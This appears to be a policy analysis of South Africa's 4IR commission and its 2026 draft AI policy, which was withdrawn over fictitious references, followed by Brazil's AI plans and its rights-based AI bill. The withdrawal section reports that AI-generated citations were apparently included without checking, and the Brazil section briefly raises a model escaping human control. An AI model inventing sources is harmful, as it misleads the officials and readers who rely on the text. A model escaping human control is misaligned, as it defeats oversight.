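The commissioners knew that most of the new national strategies were about AI, but they chose several of these cases for their focus on other subjects, such as manufacturing or public services. This was reasonable for a study of 4IR as a whole, though it shifted the comparison away from AI, the technology that has since advanced furthest. The long report covers a different set of thirteen countries, with sections on the United States and China but none on Germany or the Emirates. It also treats Industry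 4.0 as another name for 4IR, while the summary calls the distinction between them "essential".

From the seven strategies the commission drew eight lessons:

- Base the strategy on public services and human wellbeing.
- Put the state at the centre, with a senior body to coordinate departments.
- Attend to regulation, ethics and the cultural side of the internet.
- Use new technologies as a chance for funded experiments.
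- Draw on the private sector.
- Train new workers and retrain existing ones.
- Commit to particular technologies.
- Specialise in areas where the country can lead the world.

A few of the commission's ideas are easy to trace to a foreign source. Malaysia, for example, had guidelines for assessing whether firms were ready for digital manufacturing. The commissioners thought similar assessments would be useful in South Africa and suggested that the Sector Education and Training Authorities, which manage workplace training, could collect the results. They also proposed an equivalent test for government departments.

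International organisations influenced the analysis too. The commissioners used the Forum's competitiveness index, on which South Africa did worst in health, innovation and the adoption of information technology, and concluded "based on this evaluation" that the priorities should be human capital and digital infrastructure. Rankings and priorities are not usually linked this directly. The commissioners also used a table from the African Development Bank's 2019 study that listed the technologies South African industries were adopting, grouped by the bank's own five priority areas. They called the study arguably the only source of such information.

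These borrowings mostly affected how the commission measured South Africa's position. It is harder to show that they produced its recommendations, because a country with poor schools and slow internet would probably have decided to invest in both even without the Forum's index.

### The diagnosis

The commission found economic problems that long predated AI. The economy grew by an average of about 2% a year from 2010 to 2018, while the National Development Plan assumed 5.4%. Real unemployment was nearly 39%. In a 2016 reading test, 78% of grade-four pupils scored below the lowest level, meaning they could not understand what they read. About 18% of school leavers went to university, and half of those dropped out. Research spending was 0.8% of national income, roughly half the target for 2019.

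The commissioners call the decline of water and energy supply the "single-biggest threat" to the country. They also write that a country needs mature versions of the first three industrial revolutions to benefit fully from the fourth, and give "load shedding", or planned power cuts, as an example of what still needs fixing. This is hard to reconcile with the urgency elsewhere in the report. If reliable electricity has to come first, a government with little money might do better to repair power stations than to hurry into 4IR. The commissioners propose doing both, by planning digital infrastructure together with energy, water, schools and clinics.

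The commissioners' most interesting economic idea was that the state could choose its purchases to create a first market for South African technology firms. The state could not afford to build new industries, but it was the country's largest purchaser and spent most of its budget on education, health, infrastructure, social services and policing. A health department that needed software for its clinics, for instance, could buy it from a local start-up and become the firm's first large customer. The commissioners contrast this with the existing industrial policy, which mostly supported industries that sold little to the state.

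Government purchasing power is a more practical tool than a call to join a revolution, and it requires little new spending. The main objection is that a larger role for procurement could worsen corruption, which the commission itself lists among the reasons public procurement had done less than it should for small and new firms. A powerful buyer could also require suppliers to test their systems or treat workers fairly, but the diagram of the policy's expected effects instead shows better quality, more jobs, higher exports and fairer participation in the economy.

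### The eight recommendations

The summary makes eight recommendations, which the law firm Michalsons also sets out in an overview.

| Recommendation | What the commission asked for |
|---|---|
| Invest in people | Redesign training around short, stackable qualifications that match industry's needs; retrain current workers; run mass skills projects in manufacturing, farming, tourism and the creative industries |
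| Create an AI institute | Build research and practical AI skills within the state; train people across society; ensure a positive social impact |
| Support advanced manufacturing | Set up state-led research on manufacturing and new materials, building on an existing strategy |
| Secure and share data | Standardise public data; release anonymised datasets; strengthen Comsec, the state's cybersecurity company; consider a chief data officer |
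| Encourage future industries | Offer subsidies and tax breaks; use state purchasing; help small firms; regulate and tax foreign platforms |
| Build 4IR infrastructure | Extend mobile, computing and other digital infrastructure, and plan it with energy, water, health and education |
| Review policy and law | Update intellectual property rules; teach legislators about science and 4IR; review five named Acts; create fair competition between platforms |
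| Create a coordination council | Bring together government, business, labour, universities and small firms; reduce duplication |

The AI institute and the council are definite proposals, since anyone could check later whether they existed. The commission's legal advice is also specific, but its choice of laws is strange. The five Acts it names for review cover space affairs, the space agency, the state signal distributor Sentech, disaster management and the weather service, and do not include labour or data protection law.

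The commissioners do not follow their own lesson about specialising. They criticise the government's industrial plan for spreading investment without "a finite list of priorities", but their AI institute is meant to serve health, agriculture, education, energy, manufacturing, tourism and information technology. They mention one possible niche, writing that South Africa has the world's largest reserves of fluorspar, a mineral used in lithium-ion batteries, but none of their eight recommendations acts on it.

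The commissioners also leave the cost of the recommendations open. Under the proposed roadmap, most of them still need a detailed implementation strategy. The long report adds to the uncertainty with a different list of eight "major" recommendations, including a national data centre and a cybersecurity institute. Its contents page has yet another list, which includes state ownership of some data centres, fibre networks and undersea cables. According to the summary, weak public finances limit what the state can own. On funding, the commissioners are firmest about tax, arguing that the state can sustain the investments only if technology companies stop moving profits to tax havens.

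Ndabeni-Abrahams wrote that her department had begun work on an implementation plan, so the government was left to choose the priorities it had asked for advice on.

### A jobs forecast from abroad

The summary's outlook for employment is based on the Forum's 2018 jobs report, which Moll criticised. The report projected that 75 million jobs would be disrupted and 133 million created worldwide by 2022, a net gain of 58 million. The commissioners describe the net outlook as positive, though they expect job losses and a difficult transition first.

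The forecast was based on what corporate managers expected in their own companies, so it largely missed people who worked informally or in private homes. This omission matters a great deal in South Africa, where domestic workers are the largest employment group, according to the commission.

The calculation also does not show where the jobs would be. If, for example, South Africa lost 500,000 jobs to automation and gained 200,000, it would be 300,000 jobs worse off even if the world gained 58 million. New jobs might also go to different people from those who lost the old ones. The commissioners note that the growth would be away from low-skilled, repetitive and manual work, and most South African workers were in domestic or unskilled jobs, according to the same diagnosis.

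A South African equivalent would need estimates of job losses and gains for the same workers over the same period. The commission comes closest when it states, without a source, that about 60% of the labour force has roles made up largely of tasks that machines could do. This figure measures exposure to automation rather than the number of jobs employers will cut, and it has no date and no estimate of new jobs to compare it with.

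The commissioners repeat an estimate from the consultancy Accenture that better internet access could add 4.3 million jobs and R26.7 billion in productivity and earnings. That is only about R6,200 per job. Unless the two figures measure quite different things, these could hardly be full-time jobs at a living wage.

The long report's other automation figures are also inconsistent. It puts the share of jobs at risk at 47% in the United States and 9% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States. The commissioners print the two figures one after the other without explaining the difference. Such estimates tend to be much higher when researchers classify whole occupations as automatable than when they look at the separate tasks within each job.

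### Risk, ethics and workers

Section length is a rough measure of how much attention the long report gave each subject. The lengths below are the differences between the starting page numbers of consecutive sections in the report's contents list.

| Section | Pages |
|---|---|
| Technology, invention and innovation, mostly by industry | 14 |
| People and skills | 26 |
| Infrastructure, resources and natural environment | 17 |
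| Economic growth and inclusivity | 4 |
| Stakeholder relations and governance | 2 |
| Risks | 1 or less |

No heading in the contents list mentions ethics, AI safety, misuse or workers' rights. The section on risks has six entries. Three are obstacles to adoption: consumers may not know how to use the technologies, components cost too much, and systems such as blockchain need expensive computing power. Such obstacles can count as risks if a country's main problem is that it is late to adopt the technologies. The other three entries concern harm from inaccurate data, unfair advantages for those who own data, and monopolies over intellectual property.

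Page counts are a crude measure, because diagrams take up space and relevant passages can appear under other headings. They also reflect the mandate, which covered infrastructure, skills and industry but not safety. The counts cannot show whether the government left safety out because of the 4IR framing or would have done so anyway. A closer reading of the summary, and of the long report up to the end of its skills section, adds detail.

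The commissioners warn that digital government could lead to large privacy breaches and give both the state and companies more power to watch people. They write that capitalism has turned personal data into a commodity, and that fundamental rights now depend on protecting that data. They mostly treat misuse as cybercrime and propose stronger cybersecurity in response.

AI safety in the narrower sense barely appears in the commission's report. The commissioners reviewed an American research plan that includes a strategy to ensure the "safety and security" of AI systems, but their version refers to the "well-being and security" of AI. They also credit Japan with draft ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission. Both look like careless mistakes. Timing partly explains the lack of attention to safety, since the language models of early 2020 could do far less than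 today's. But the commissioners had encountered the subject in the American plan and did not develop it.

They have more to say about labour, much of it from the International Labour Organization's Global Commission on the Future of Work, which Ramaphosa had co-chaired. About a page of the skills section asks for:

- basic rights for all workers whatever their contract, including adequate pay, limits on hours and safe conditions
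- a right to disconnect from work outside working hours
- guaranteed minimum hours, and extra pay for work that employers do not guarantee
- stronger collective representation, including for people who work through online platforms
- minimum rights on those platforms, and human control over final decisions that affect work

The last item is the closest the commissioners come to human oversight of AI. Much of this passage reads as if someone had replaced the original words with synonyms, and whoever approved the text probably did not read it closely. "Collective representation" becomes "aggregate portrayal" in one sentence, and "decent work" becomes "better than average work".

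Elsewhere the commissioners call for a social protection scheme for small businesses and the informal sector, and for new labour and tax laws to regulate gig work, meaning short jobs that people find mostly through online platforms. They also see gig work as an opportunity for unemployed young people. They want the law to recognise online project work as legitimate and companies to receive incentives to build more platforms. In their account of India's strategy, they describe data labelling (sorting or annotating the material used to train AI) as a source of jobs that need little technical skill, but they do not comment there on pay or conditions.

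Little of this reached the eight recommendations. They focus mainly on retraining workers, and labour has a place on the coordination council, but none includes a guarantee of basic rights or protection for gig workers. The rules proposed for platforms concern tax and competition. Brookings has a similar passage, in which the government promises to protect citizens from the harmful effects of technology where necessary, then turns to retraining and new school curricula.

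The commissioners give much firmer advice on infrastructure than on labour. They propose barring anyone from occupying a new building until it has fibre-optic cable installed to a minimum standard. For social dialogue, collective representation and decent work, they ask business, labour and entrepreneurs' organisations to see that the issues are "mainstreamed and coordinated".

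## What became of the commission's advice

The AI institute is the only one of the commission's eight recommendations that the government clearly carried out. The government acted on parts of several others, then turned from a 4IR strategy to an AI policy. It published a draft policy in April 2026 and withdrew it sixteen days later because the reference list contained sources that did not exist.

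### Results by 2026

Ndabeni-Abrahams announced the report to the press in October 2020, a month after Cabinet approved it, according to *4IR Commission Report Recommendations gazetted* (2020) by SAnews, the government news agency. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Statement by the Minister of Communications and Digital Technologies on the progress* adds that a new 4IR project office would write an implementation plan for the president "as soon as possible".

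In June 2022 the columnist Johan Steyn wrote in *SA lags several African countries on AI policy* that the government had implemented none of the commission's recommendations. He quoted the commission's demand for clear accountability and a time frame that everyone could monitor. The two accounts are compatible, since a department can appoint people to write an implementation plan without carrying any of it out. The department's 2026 draft policy cites the commission's report but mentions no such plan.

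The table below lists each recommendation and what followed. Its main sources are *Adopting artificial intelligence for all citizens*, by the South African computer scientists Chiwewe and Marivate, and the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). The draft policy often proposes things that the commission had already asked for.

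| Recommendation | What followed | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in people | A programme to train 500,000 people in digital skills; work on adding robotics and coding to the school curriculum | Partly carried out |
| Create an AI institute | An institute at four universities, from 2022 | Carried out, with doubts about funding |
| Support advanced manufacturing | A ten-year research programme on digital technologies with the CSIR, from 2021 | Related work, not specific to manufacturing |
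| Secure and share data | A national policy on data and cloud computing; a big data strategy | Partly carried out; AI-ready public datasets still a proposal |
| Encourage future industries | A tax incentive for research | State purchasing from start-ups still a proposal |
| Build 4IR infrastructure | Continued work on a national research network and supercomputing centre | National data centre still a proposal |
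| Review policy and law | An AI policy framework in 2024 and the 2026 draft | None of the five Acts the commission named is on the draft's list of relevant laws |
| Create a coordination council | No council in Chiwewe and Marivate's list of governing bodies | Apparently not carried out |

Some of this would probably have happened without the commission. The framework for the research network, for example, dates from 2014. The commission's influence is clearest in the science department's ten-year plan, which Chiwewe and Marivate say drew on the commission's review of foreign strategies. They mention grants from the National Research Foundation and the trade department, but give no funding amounts for the institute or any other recommendation.

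The AI institute has sites in Tshwane, Johannesburg, the Free State and the Western Cape. Chiwewe and Marivate do not give the month it began, so Steyn's June 2022 account could have been correct at the time but out of date by December. The commission wanted AI skills within the state, and placing the institute at universities only partly meets that aim. In 2026 the department proposed to review the institute's mandate and ensure that it was "sufficiently funded", which suggests that it was short of money.

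Tinyiko Maluleke, the head of Tshwane University of Technology, said poor implementation had left the 4IR strategy largely ineffective, according to Ujamaa Live's *SA must get to grips with AI to progress with 4IR*. His university hosts one of the AI hubs that the department lists, so he would benefit from more spending on them but is also well placed to know how much money has arrived.

### From "4IR" to "AI"

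In August 2024 the communications department published a National AI Policy Framework, which the law firm Bowmans, in *South Africa* (2026), describes as founding principles for the responsible use of AI across many sectors. The drafters of the 2026 policy started from this framework and 32 submissions on it. They say they added an ethics board, an ombudsperson and the principle of "intergenerational equity", meaning that AI should serve future generations as well as the present one.

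Meanwhile a second body, the National Advisory Council on Innovation, was working on a national AI strategy. It had asked the CSIR to lead the work and published its recommendations in 2025. The commission had proposed a coordination council partly to prevent this kind of duplication. The drafters list the advisory council's recommendations among their references but do not explain how a strategy would differ from their policy.

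The phrase "fourth industrial revolution" became much less prominent. Apart from references to the commission, the drafters use it only twice. In the first instance, they repeat Schwab's language about the fusion of the physical, digital and biological, place AI "at the core of 4IR", and predict, without citing a source, that AI will add $19.9 trillion to the world economy by 2030. In the second, they call AI a key driver of the revolution.

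The older label, 4IR, remained in use in training and public events. SAnews' *Advancing skills development to meet 4IR demands* reports that Deputy President Paul Mashatile opened a "4IR lab" at a technical college in Mpumalanga in April 2026. South Africa's Parliament has held 4IR roundtables, expos and awareness campaigns since 2019.

The drafters changed the commission's vocabulary more than its diagnosis. Like the commissioners, they see lateness as a problem, and they warn that South Africa "risks falling behind" without a coherent AI policy and must keep pace with the rest of the world. But they now also give a good deal of attention to the harm AI might do.

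### The 2026 draft

The draft runs to 86 pages and proposes seven new bodies.

| Body | Task |
|---|---|
| National AI Commission or Office | Coordinate policy and monitor progress |
| AI Ethics Board | Enforce ethical rules on bias, privacy and fairness |
| AI Regulatory Authority | Audit and certify AI systems |
| AI Ombudsperson | Hear challenges to decisions made with AI |
| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate people harmed by AI when liability is unclear |
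| National AI Safety Institute | Study AI safety with similar institutes abroad and issue guidelines |
| AI-Powered Monitoring Centre | Track how efficiently the state delivers services |

The drafters would let some of these bodies share an office, which would save money, but they don't estimate any costs. They model the superfund on the Road Accident Fund, which compensates crash victims from a levy on fuel, but they don't name an equivalent levy for AI. They also seem unsure how many bodies they want. The Regulatory Authority becomes a Regulatory Council further down the same page, and a separate National AI Regulatory Forum appears on the next.

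The risk rules borrow from the European Union's AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on more dangerous uses. Under the draft, a bank that used AI to score loan applicants would have to explain the results, name an official accountable for them and give customers a way to challenge them. Regulators would require bias tests for high-stakes systems, and independent assessors would certify them. The drafters give examples of high-risk uses, including healthcare, policing and the control of water and energy systems, but no full list or test for deciding new cases.

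The drafters leave other choices open, labelling several approaches as an "option", including licences for high-risk systems and new legislation. They promise not to burden low-risk applications but ask for gender and human rights assessments of "all AI systems", which, read literally, would include low-risk ones such as spam filters. They defend the loose wording as an invitation to industry and experts to help define the terms. This is reasonable for a consultation document, but in some places it left people with little to comment on.

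On safety, the draft covers deepfakes, cyberattacks, disinformation and systems that manipulate children. It also calls for "safety brakes" in critical systems, which must always remain under human control. It says that some of the most capable general-purpose models present "unpredictable risks" and need separate regulatory thresholds, but leaves the subject to further policy work.

One of their proposals for human oversight rests on a misunderstanding. They want to keep people involved in important decisions partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answers those people prefer. This training happens before a government department uses the model, and usually in another country. A clinic in Limpopo that rents an American model would still need someone on its own staff with the time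 and authority to overrule it.

The timetable was already out of date when the draft was published, because it scheduled the policy to be completed in the 2025/26 financial year, which had ended ten days earlier. Mzekandaba (2026) reported that officials had told Parliament in February that they expected to complete the process in 2027/28. The drafters planned to secure funding for the new bodies in the second year and carry out all remaining measures in the third.

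### Risk and work compared with 2020

The draft gives risk much more space than the commission's long report did in 2020. Its six policy pillars take up 37 pages, of which responsible governance and ethical AI account for 13, and talent and infrastructure for seven. In the commission's report, the section on risks had a page at most, while people and skills had 26. The page counts for both documents are based on the pages where sections start.

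The new label does not explain all of this change. The commission's mandate was to make industries competitive, while the department's was to write an AI policy. ChatGPT and the EU's AI Act also appeared between the two documents, and the drafters had international principles to copy from. But they kept the warning about falling behind and still wrote at length about harm, so a government can evidently do both.

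Workers gained less, though the drafters propose retraining, research on which jobs AI will affect and a "labour market transition strategy". They also ask the government to protect "virtual and digital workers across the AI value chain", with fair pay, psychological care and updated labour rules. These protections would cover people who label data or moderate content for foreign companies, a group the commission's recommendations had left out. However, the commission's long report had about a page on labour rights, and the drafters omitted its requests for collective representation, guaranteed hours and a right to disconnect.

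It is also unclear who would enforce the protections. The draft gives roles to seven departments and agencies and seats on the regulatory forum to several more, but gives the labour ministry neither. The reference list names 28 submissions on the 2024 framework, from organisations such as Microsoft, Huawei, the state electricity company Eskom and the banking association, but none from a trade union.

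### The withdrawal

Cabinet approved the draft over two sittings in March and April 2026, and the department gazetted it on 10 April for comment until 10 June. Reports soon emerged that some of its sources did not exist. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it on 26 April in a statement on X, according to *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Fasken. At least 10% of the academic references were fictitious, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

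Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. He called the failure more than "a mere technical issue" and promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality control, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). When he briefed Parliament's communications committee a month later, its members were dissatisfied with his department's account, ITWeb reported. At that time, the department hoped to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027.

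Cabinet approved the withdrawal on 5 June. According to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026), the minister in the presidency, Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, said the withdrawal would allow a rework so that the policy achieved its goals and set national standards for ethical AI. The department also recruited an advisory panel, which includes Marivate, under Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand. ITWeb reported that the panel advises the minister, but a team in the department writes the text.

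*Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that by late July the plan was for the government to issue guidelines and leave each sector to write its own AI strategy. The April draft had already called for sector strategies, so the July plan changed the policy's emphasis more than its direction. This approach could let people who understand hospitals or banks make the decisions about them, but it could also leave nobody responsible for a general-purpose model that hospitals, banks and schools all use.

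The schedule then slipped. The drafting team had until 30 November to finish, and the policy is due before Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that, according to van Rooyen's *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026). In November the officials rewriting the policy told the parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it. The committee was meanwhile considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026).

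On 1 December, *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules* (Whitehead, 2026) was still urging the government to use the rewrite well, and no new text was public. Until the government publishes one, South Africans depend on older laws such as the Protection of Personal Information Act, which restricts some automated decisions.

### Drafting capacity

A shortage of money does not explain the invented references very well, because one person could probably have looked up all 67 entries in the list in a day or two. The draft also passed through several layers of review. Malatsi said his side had given the department "very, very robust" feedback from the first draft onwards, according to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026). The reviewers most likely missed the problem because they did not examine the bibliography, as the headline of *'We Didn't Interrogate the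 Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) suggests.

South Africa had people who could have helped. Chiwewe and Marivate write that the number of university-level AI courses rose from two in 2017 to 54 in 2023, and an AI research network spans eight universities. The department consulted widely on the framework, but it convened its expert panel only after the draft had failed.

The draft shows other signs of weak editing besides the invented sources. The drafters call the AI institute the "Artificial Institute of South Africa". They cite a paper on predicting share prices in Nepal to support a sentence about machine learning in healthcare, finance and digital markets. In 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, the commission's long report had similar faults, including garbled synonyms and guidelines credited to the wrong country. Generative AI seems to have made an existing weakness worse, because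 an invented reference looks more convincing than a clumsy sentence.

The invented references did little direct damage to the policy's substance. The last footnote is on page 21, four pages before the list of new bodies, so apart from sources mentioned in passing, the drafters cite nothing for their institutions, risk rules or labour provisions. Correcting the bibliography would not fill this more important gap, because readers still could not tell why South Africa needs an insurance superfund or whether seven bodies would work better than two.

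Framing may have contributed, but the evidence is thin. Twenty months passed between the framework and the draft, which does not suggest that fear of falling behind made the government publish before it was ready. The framing more plausibly contributed by making the subject so broad. Both the commissioners and the drafters expected technology to transform every part of society, and the drafters covered satellites, indigenous languages, land allocation, quantum computing and children's advertising in one document. Few officials could have judged the evidence on all of these, though even a narrower policy would have needed someone to check the references.

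## Brazil: industrial plans and a rights-based AI bill

Brazil has divided the work of governing AI among several institutions, whereas South Africa tried to cover it in a single policy. The industry and science ministries write plans to help companies develop and adopt AI, while Congress has spent years on a bill about what AI systems are allowed to do to people. The language of a fourth industrial revolution appears mostly in the ministries' plans, and the bill draws far more on data protection law and European regulation.

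### Industry 4.0 and the 2021 strategy

In March 2018 the industry ministry launched a Brazilian Agenda for Industry 4.0 at the World Economic Forum's Latin American meeting in São Paulo. The agenda's website treated Industry 4.0 and 4IR as the same thing and borrowed Schwab's language about fusion, but its measures were closer to the German programme. They helped factories assess how digitised they were and borrow money for new equipment. Officials estimated that industry could save at least R$73 billion a year. Much of the equipment comes from abroad, so the agenda mostly helped Brazilian factories buy from foreign manufacturers.

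The government later kept the aim but gave it less prominence. Nova Indústria Brasil ("New Industry Brazil"), the industrial policy of January 2024, offered about R$300 billion in financing by 2026. One target was to digitise 90% of industrial companies by 2033, up from 23.5%. The policy continued after Brazil's 4IR centre closed, two months after the launch.

The science ministry published the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy in April 2021. It has three general themes (law and ethics, governance, and international cooperation) and six narrower ones (education, workforce training, research, industry, public services, and public security). Critics complained that it lacked a budget, deadlines, and measurable targets.

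In *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to measure the progress of Brazil's AI strategy while advising on its revision. They started with 56 indicators from a research centre linked to the science ministry, counted how often each appeared in foreign strategies, and arrived at 30 that Brazil could feasibly collect. Some indicators that were common abroad did not fit the strategy's themes, which suggested gaps in the strategy, though Pelissari and colleagues accept that such a mismatch can also mean Brazil has different priorities. Argentina's 2019 plan had more than 70 indicators, which shows that the lack of them in Brazil's strategy was avoidable.

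### The 2024 AI plan

In July 2024, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government responded to the complaint about funding with the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan, which budgeted about R$23 billion (then roughly $4 billion) for 2024 to 2028.

| Spending line | R$ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI for business innovation | 13.79 | 60% |
| Computing infrastructure and AI development | 5.79 | 25% |
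| AI in public services | 1.76 | 8% |
| Education and training | 1.15 | 5% |
| Short-term projects, for example in health | 0.44 | 2% |
| Regulation and governance | 0.10 | 0.4% |

The state would give away less than the headline figure, because much of the business funding consists of loans. The tiny share for regulation is also a poor measure of priorities, because writing and enforcing rules costs far less than building a supercomputer, and the main legal work was taking place in Congress.

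The plan's main concern is sovereignty. It proposes a supercomputer that would rank among the world's five most powerful, language models trained on Brazilian data in Portuguese, and a state-run cloud for public records. In 2018, Brazil had borrowed the diagnosis that it was late and needed to buy technology sooner. The new plan instead treats the problem as too much dependence, which may require Brazil to build some technology itself, even if the result is worse at first. The plan would only partly reduce that dependence, since the supercomputer would still need foreign chips.

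### A commission of jurists

In September 2021 the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, approved Bill 21/2020, the first AI bill to pass either house of Congress. It was mostly a list of principles. In February 2022 the president of the Senate, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed a commission of 18 jurists to draft a replacement for it and for two Senate bills. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission. Laura Schertel Mendes, a data protection scholar, was its rapporteur, the member responsible for the text.

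Villas Bôas Cueva described the commission's work in his closing speech, Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022). The commission held 12 panels over four days of public hearings and received 102 written submissions. It then ran a two-day international seminar, whose speakers included two European Commission officials, a lawyer from the US Federal Trade Commission, a representative of IBM and one person from the World Economic Forum. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for his warnings about losing control of advanced AI, spoke on a panel about democracy and fundamental rights.

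The commission delivered its draft in December 2022. It opened with twelve principles, including effective human supervision and precaution against "systemic risks", and then set out the rights of people affected by AI. Risk categories and governance rules followed. Pacheco introduced the draft as Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023.

### What the bill would require

The Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024, after almost 200 proposed amendments, according to Brasil de Fato (2024), a left-wing news site. MundoCoop, a magazine for cooperatives, lists three risk tiers in the bill and the columnist Vilela lists four, but only the top two carry special rules.

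The bill bans uses of AI in its highest tier, excessive risk. Vilela mentions weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and systems that predict crimes. The bill also bans systems that facilitate the sexual abuse of children, and stops the state from ranking people by their social behaviour in an "illegitimate or disproportionate" way when deciding who gets services. It restricts live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for police work.

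High-risk uses include recruitment, access to education and essential services, medical diagnosis, policing and the courts. Developers or users of such systems must assess the systems' effects on people's rights and take steps against bias. A hospital that used AI to decide which patients to treat first, for example, would have to do more than a shop that used AI to filter spam.

Whatever the risk tier, people have the right to know that they are dealing with an AI system, to privacy, and to freedom from unlawful discrimination. In high-risk cases, they can also demand an explanation, contest the decision and ask a human to review it.

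The bill sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose and generative models. If a model poses a systemic risk, its developer must document tests for foreseeable dangers, record those it could not remove and publish a summary of the training data. The bill defines systemic risk by a model's effects on fundamental rights. The European Union's AI Act presumes such a risk above a fixed amount of computing power, which is easier to check. It is unclear whether the Brazilian definition would cover a model that has escaped human control but not yet harmed anyone.

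Existing agencies would do most of the regulating. The health regulator, for example, would oversee medical AI, and the data protection authority would coordinate a National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA). The SIA would regulate sectors that have no regulator of their own. Fines could reach 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million (roughly $10 million) for each violation. A fine that size could hurt a Brazilian start-up, but the largest American developers could easily afford it. Regulators could also suspend a system, which would be a stronger threat to a foreign company with many Brazilian customers.

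Developers would have to disclose which copyrighted works they used in training. Artists, writers and publishers could refuse permission for commercial training or demand payment, while research institutions, libraries and museums would have exceptions.

The bill protects workers most firmly through its high-risk list. The list covers software that screens job applicants, allocates tasks, monitors performance or helps decide on promotion and dismissal, so a rejected applicant could ask for an explanation and a human review. The section on labour is weaker. It directs the authorities and the labour ministry to write guidelines that reduce job losses, encourage training and support collective bargaining, but it does not require an employer to negotiate before replacing staff with AI.

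### What changed and who wanted it

The temporary Senate committee on the bill started work in August 2023. Its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, belonged to former president Jair Bolsonaro's Liberal Party. At a meeting on 28 November 2024, Gomes described the latest version of the bill and the amendments he had accepted. The transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), is the source for most of the table below.

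| Change | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|
| A preliminary risk assessment became voluntary good practice | Mara Gabrilli |
| Use on a large scale no longer counted towards high risk | Izalci Lucas |
| Companies no longer had to appoint an officer for AI governance | Marcos Pontes, Marcos Rogério, Laércio Oliveira |
| Research and testing before release became largely exempt | Marcos Rogério, Laércio Oliveira |
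| Training programmes for workers were added | Fabiano Contarato, Izalci Lucas and Mecias de Jesus, with late support from Rogério Carvalho |
| Protection for children became stronger | Alessandro Vieira |
| Incentives for data centres were added | Carlos Viana, the committee's chairman |
| Risk to "information integrity" no longer counted towards high risk, and Article 31 disappeared | The opposition, led by Marcos Rogério |

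Making the assessment voluntary may be the most important of these changes. Under the jurists' draft, a developer had to work out a system's risk level before selling it. If companies can skip this step, a regulator may not learn that a system is high-risk until it has harmed someone. Gomes presented the change as an incentive for companies to manage risk actively instead of merely complying.

The last row came from a deal between the government and the opposition on 5 December 2024. Rogério said he feared for freedom of expression, and the government's leader in Congress, Randolfe Rodrigues, dismissed the deleted text as "somewhat confusing". But Article 31 covered more than disinformation. According to an Agência Brasil report republished by Brasil de Fato, it would have made developers identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and the environment before a commercial release.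 André Fernandes, whose research institute belongs to a coalition of digital rights groups, said the cuts weakened the bill but might have little effect, because information integrity remained one of the bill's founding principles.

Business lobbying was strong. Pressure from technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry, along with right-wing resistance, blocked an earlier attempt to vote in committee, Brasil de Fato reported. In another article, it named Google and Meta among the opponents. The Senate also left social media algorithms off the high-risk list, but the companies did not win everything. A group of artists led by the producer Paula Lavigne met Pacheco and Rodrigues to defend copyright, according to Congresso em Foco, and the copyright chapter survived.

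Viana's amendment added industrial policy to the bill. He told the committee that Brazil was still far from competing with the creators of AI, but could become a major host for data centres because it had clean energy and no earthquakes. This is a more modest goal than the sovereignty in Lula's plan, because a country can host foreign companies' servers without controlling the models that run on them.

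### Two years in the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). A special committee held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, which the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025) analysed. The committee's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, then had to write a new report.

The government also introduced a companion bill to create the SIA. Only the president can propose laws that create federal bodies or give them new duties, so a regulator created by a senator's bill could have been challenged in court.

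In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote because Ribeiro had not finished his work on the AI bill and Motta wanted to reach an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The same month, Ribeiro asked for priority for a separate bill on data centre incentives (Sobreira, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*, 2026). The AI vote was then postponed until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026).

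On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). It had apparently not come to a vote by early December. If the deputies amend it, it goes back to the Senate. The Chamber has also delayed a separate digital markets bill, most recently on 24 November, according to Altoé's *Câmara adia novamente votação do projeto de lei de mercados digitais* (2026).

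Smaller bills have moved a little further. In June, a Chamber committee approved one that would give consumers a right to human review of automated decisions, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* reports that a committee also approved a bill that would apply data protection rules to the data AI systems use. Brazil could therefore end up with some of the rights in Bill 2338 but none of its duties for general-purpose models.

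### Why the bill is about rights

Data protection law best explains the content of the rights in the AI bill. A 2011 law on credit records already let people request a review of decisions made entirely by machine. The General Data Protection Law (LGPD) of 2018 extended this right to all personal data. In 2019, Congress tried to require that a human carry out the review, but Bolsonaro vetoed the requirement. The AI bill would restore it for high-risk systems.

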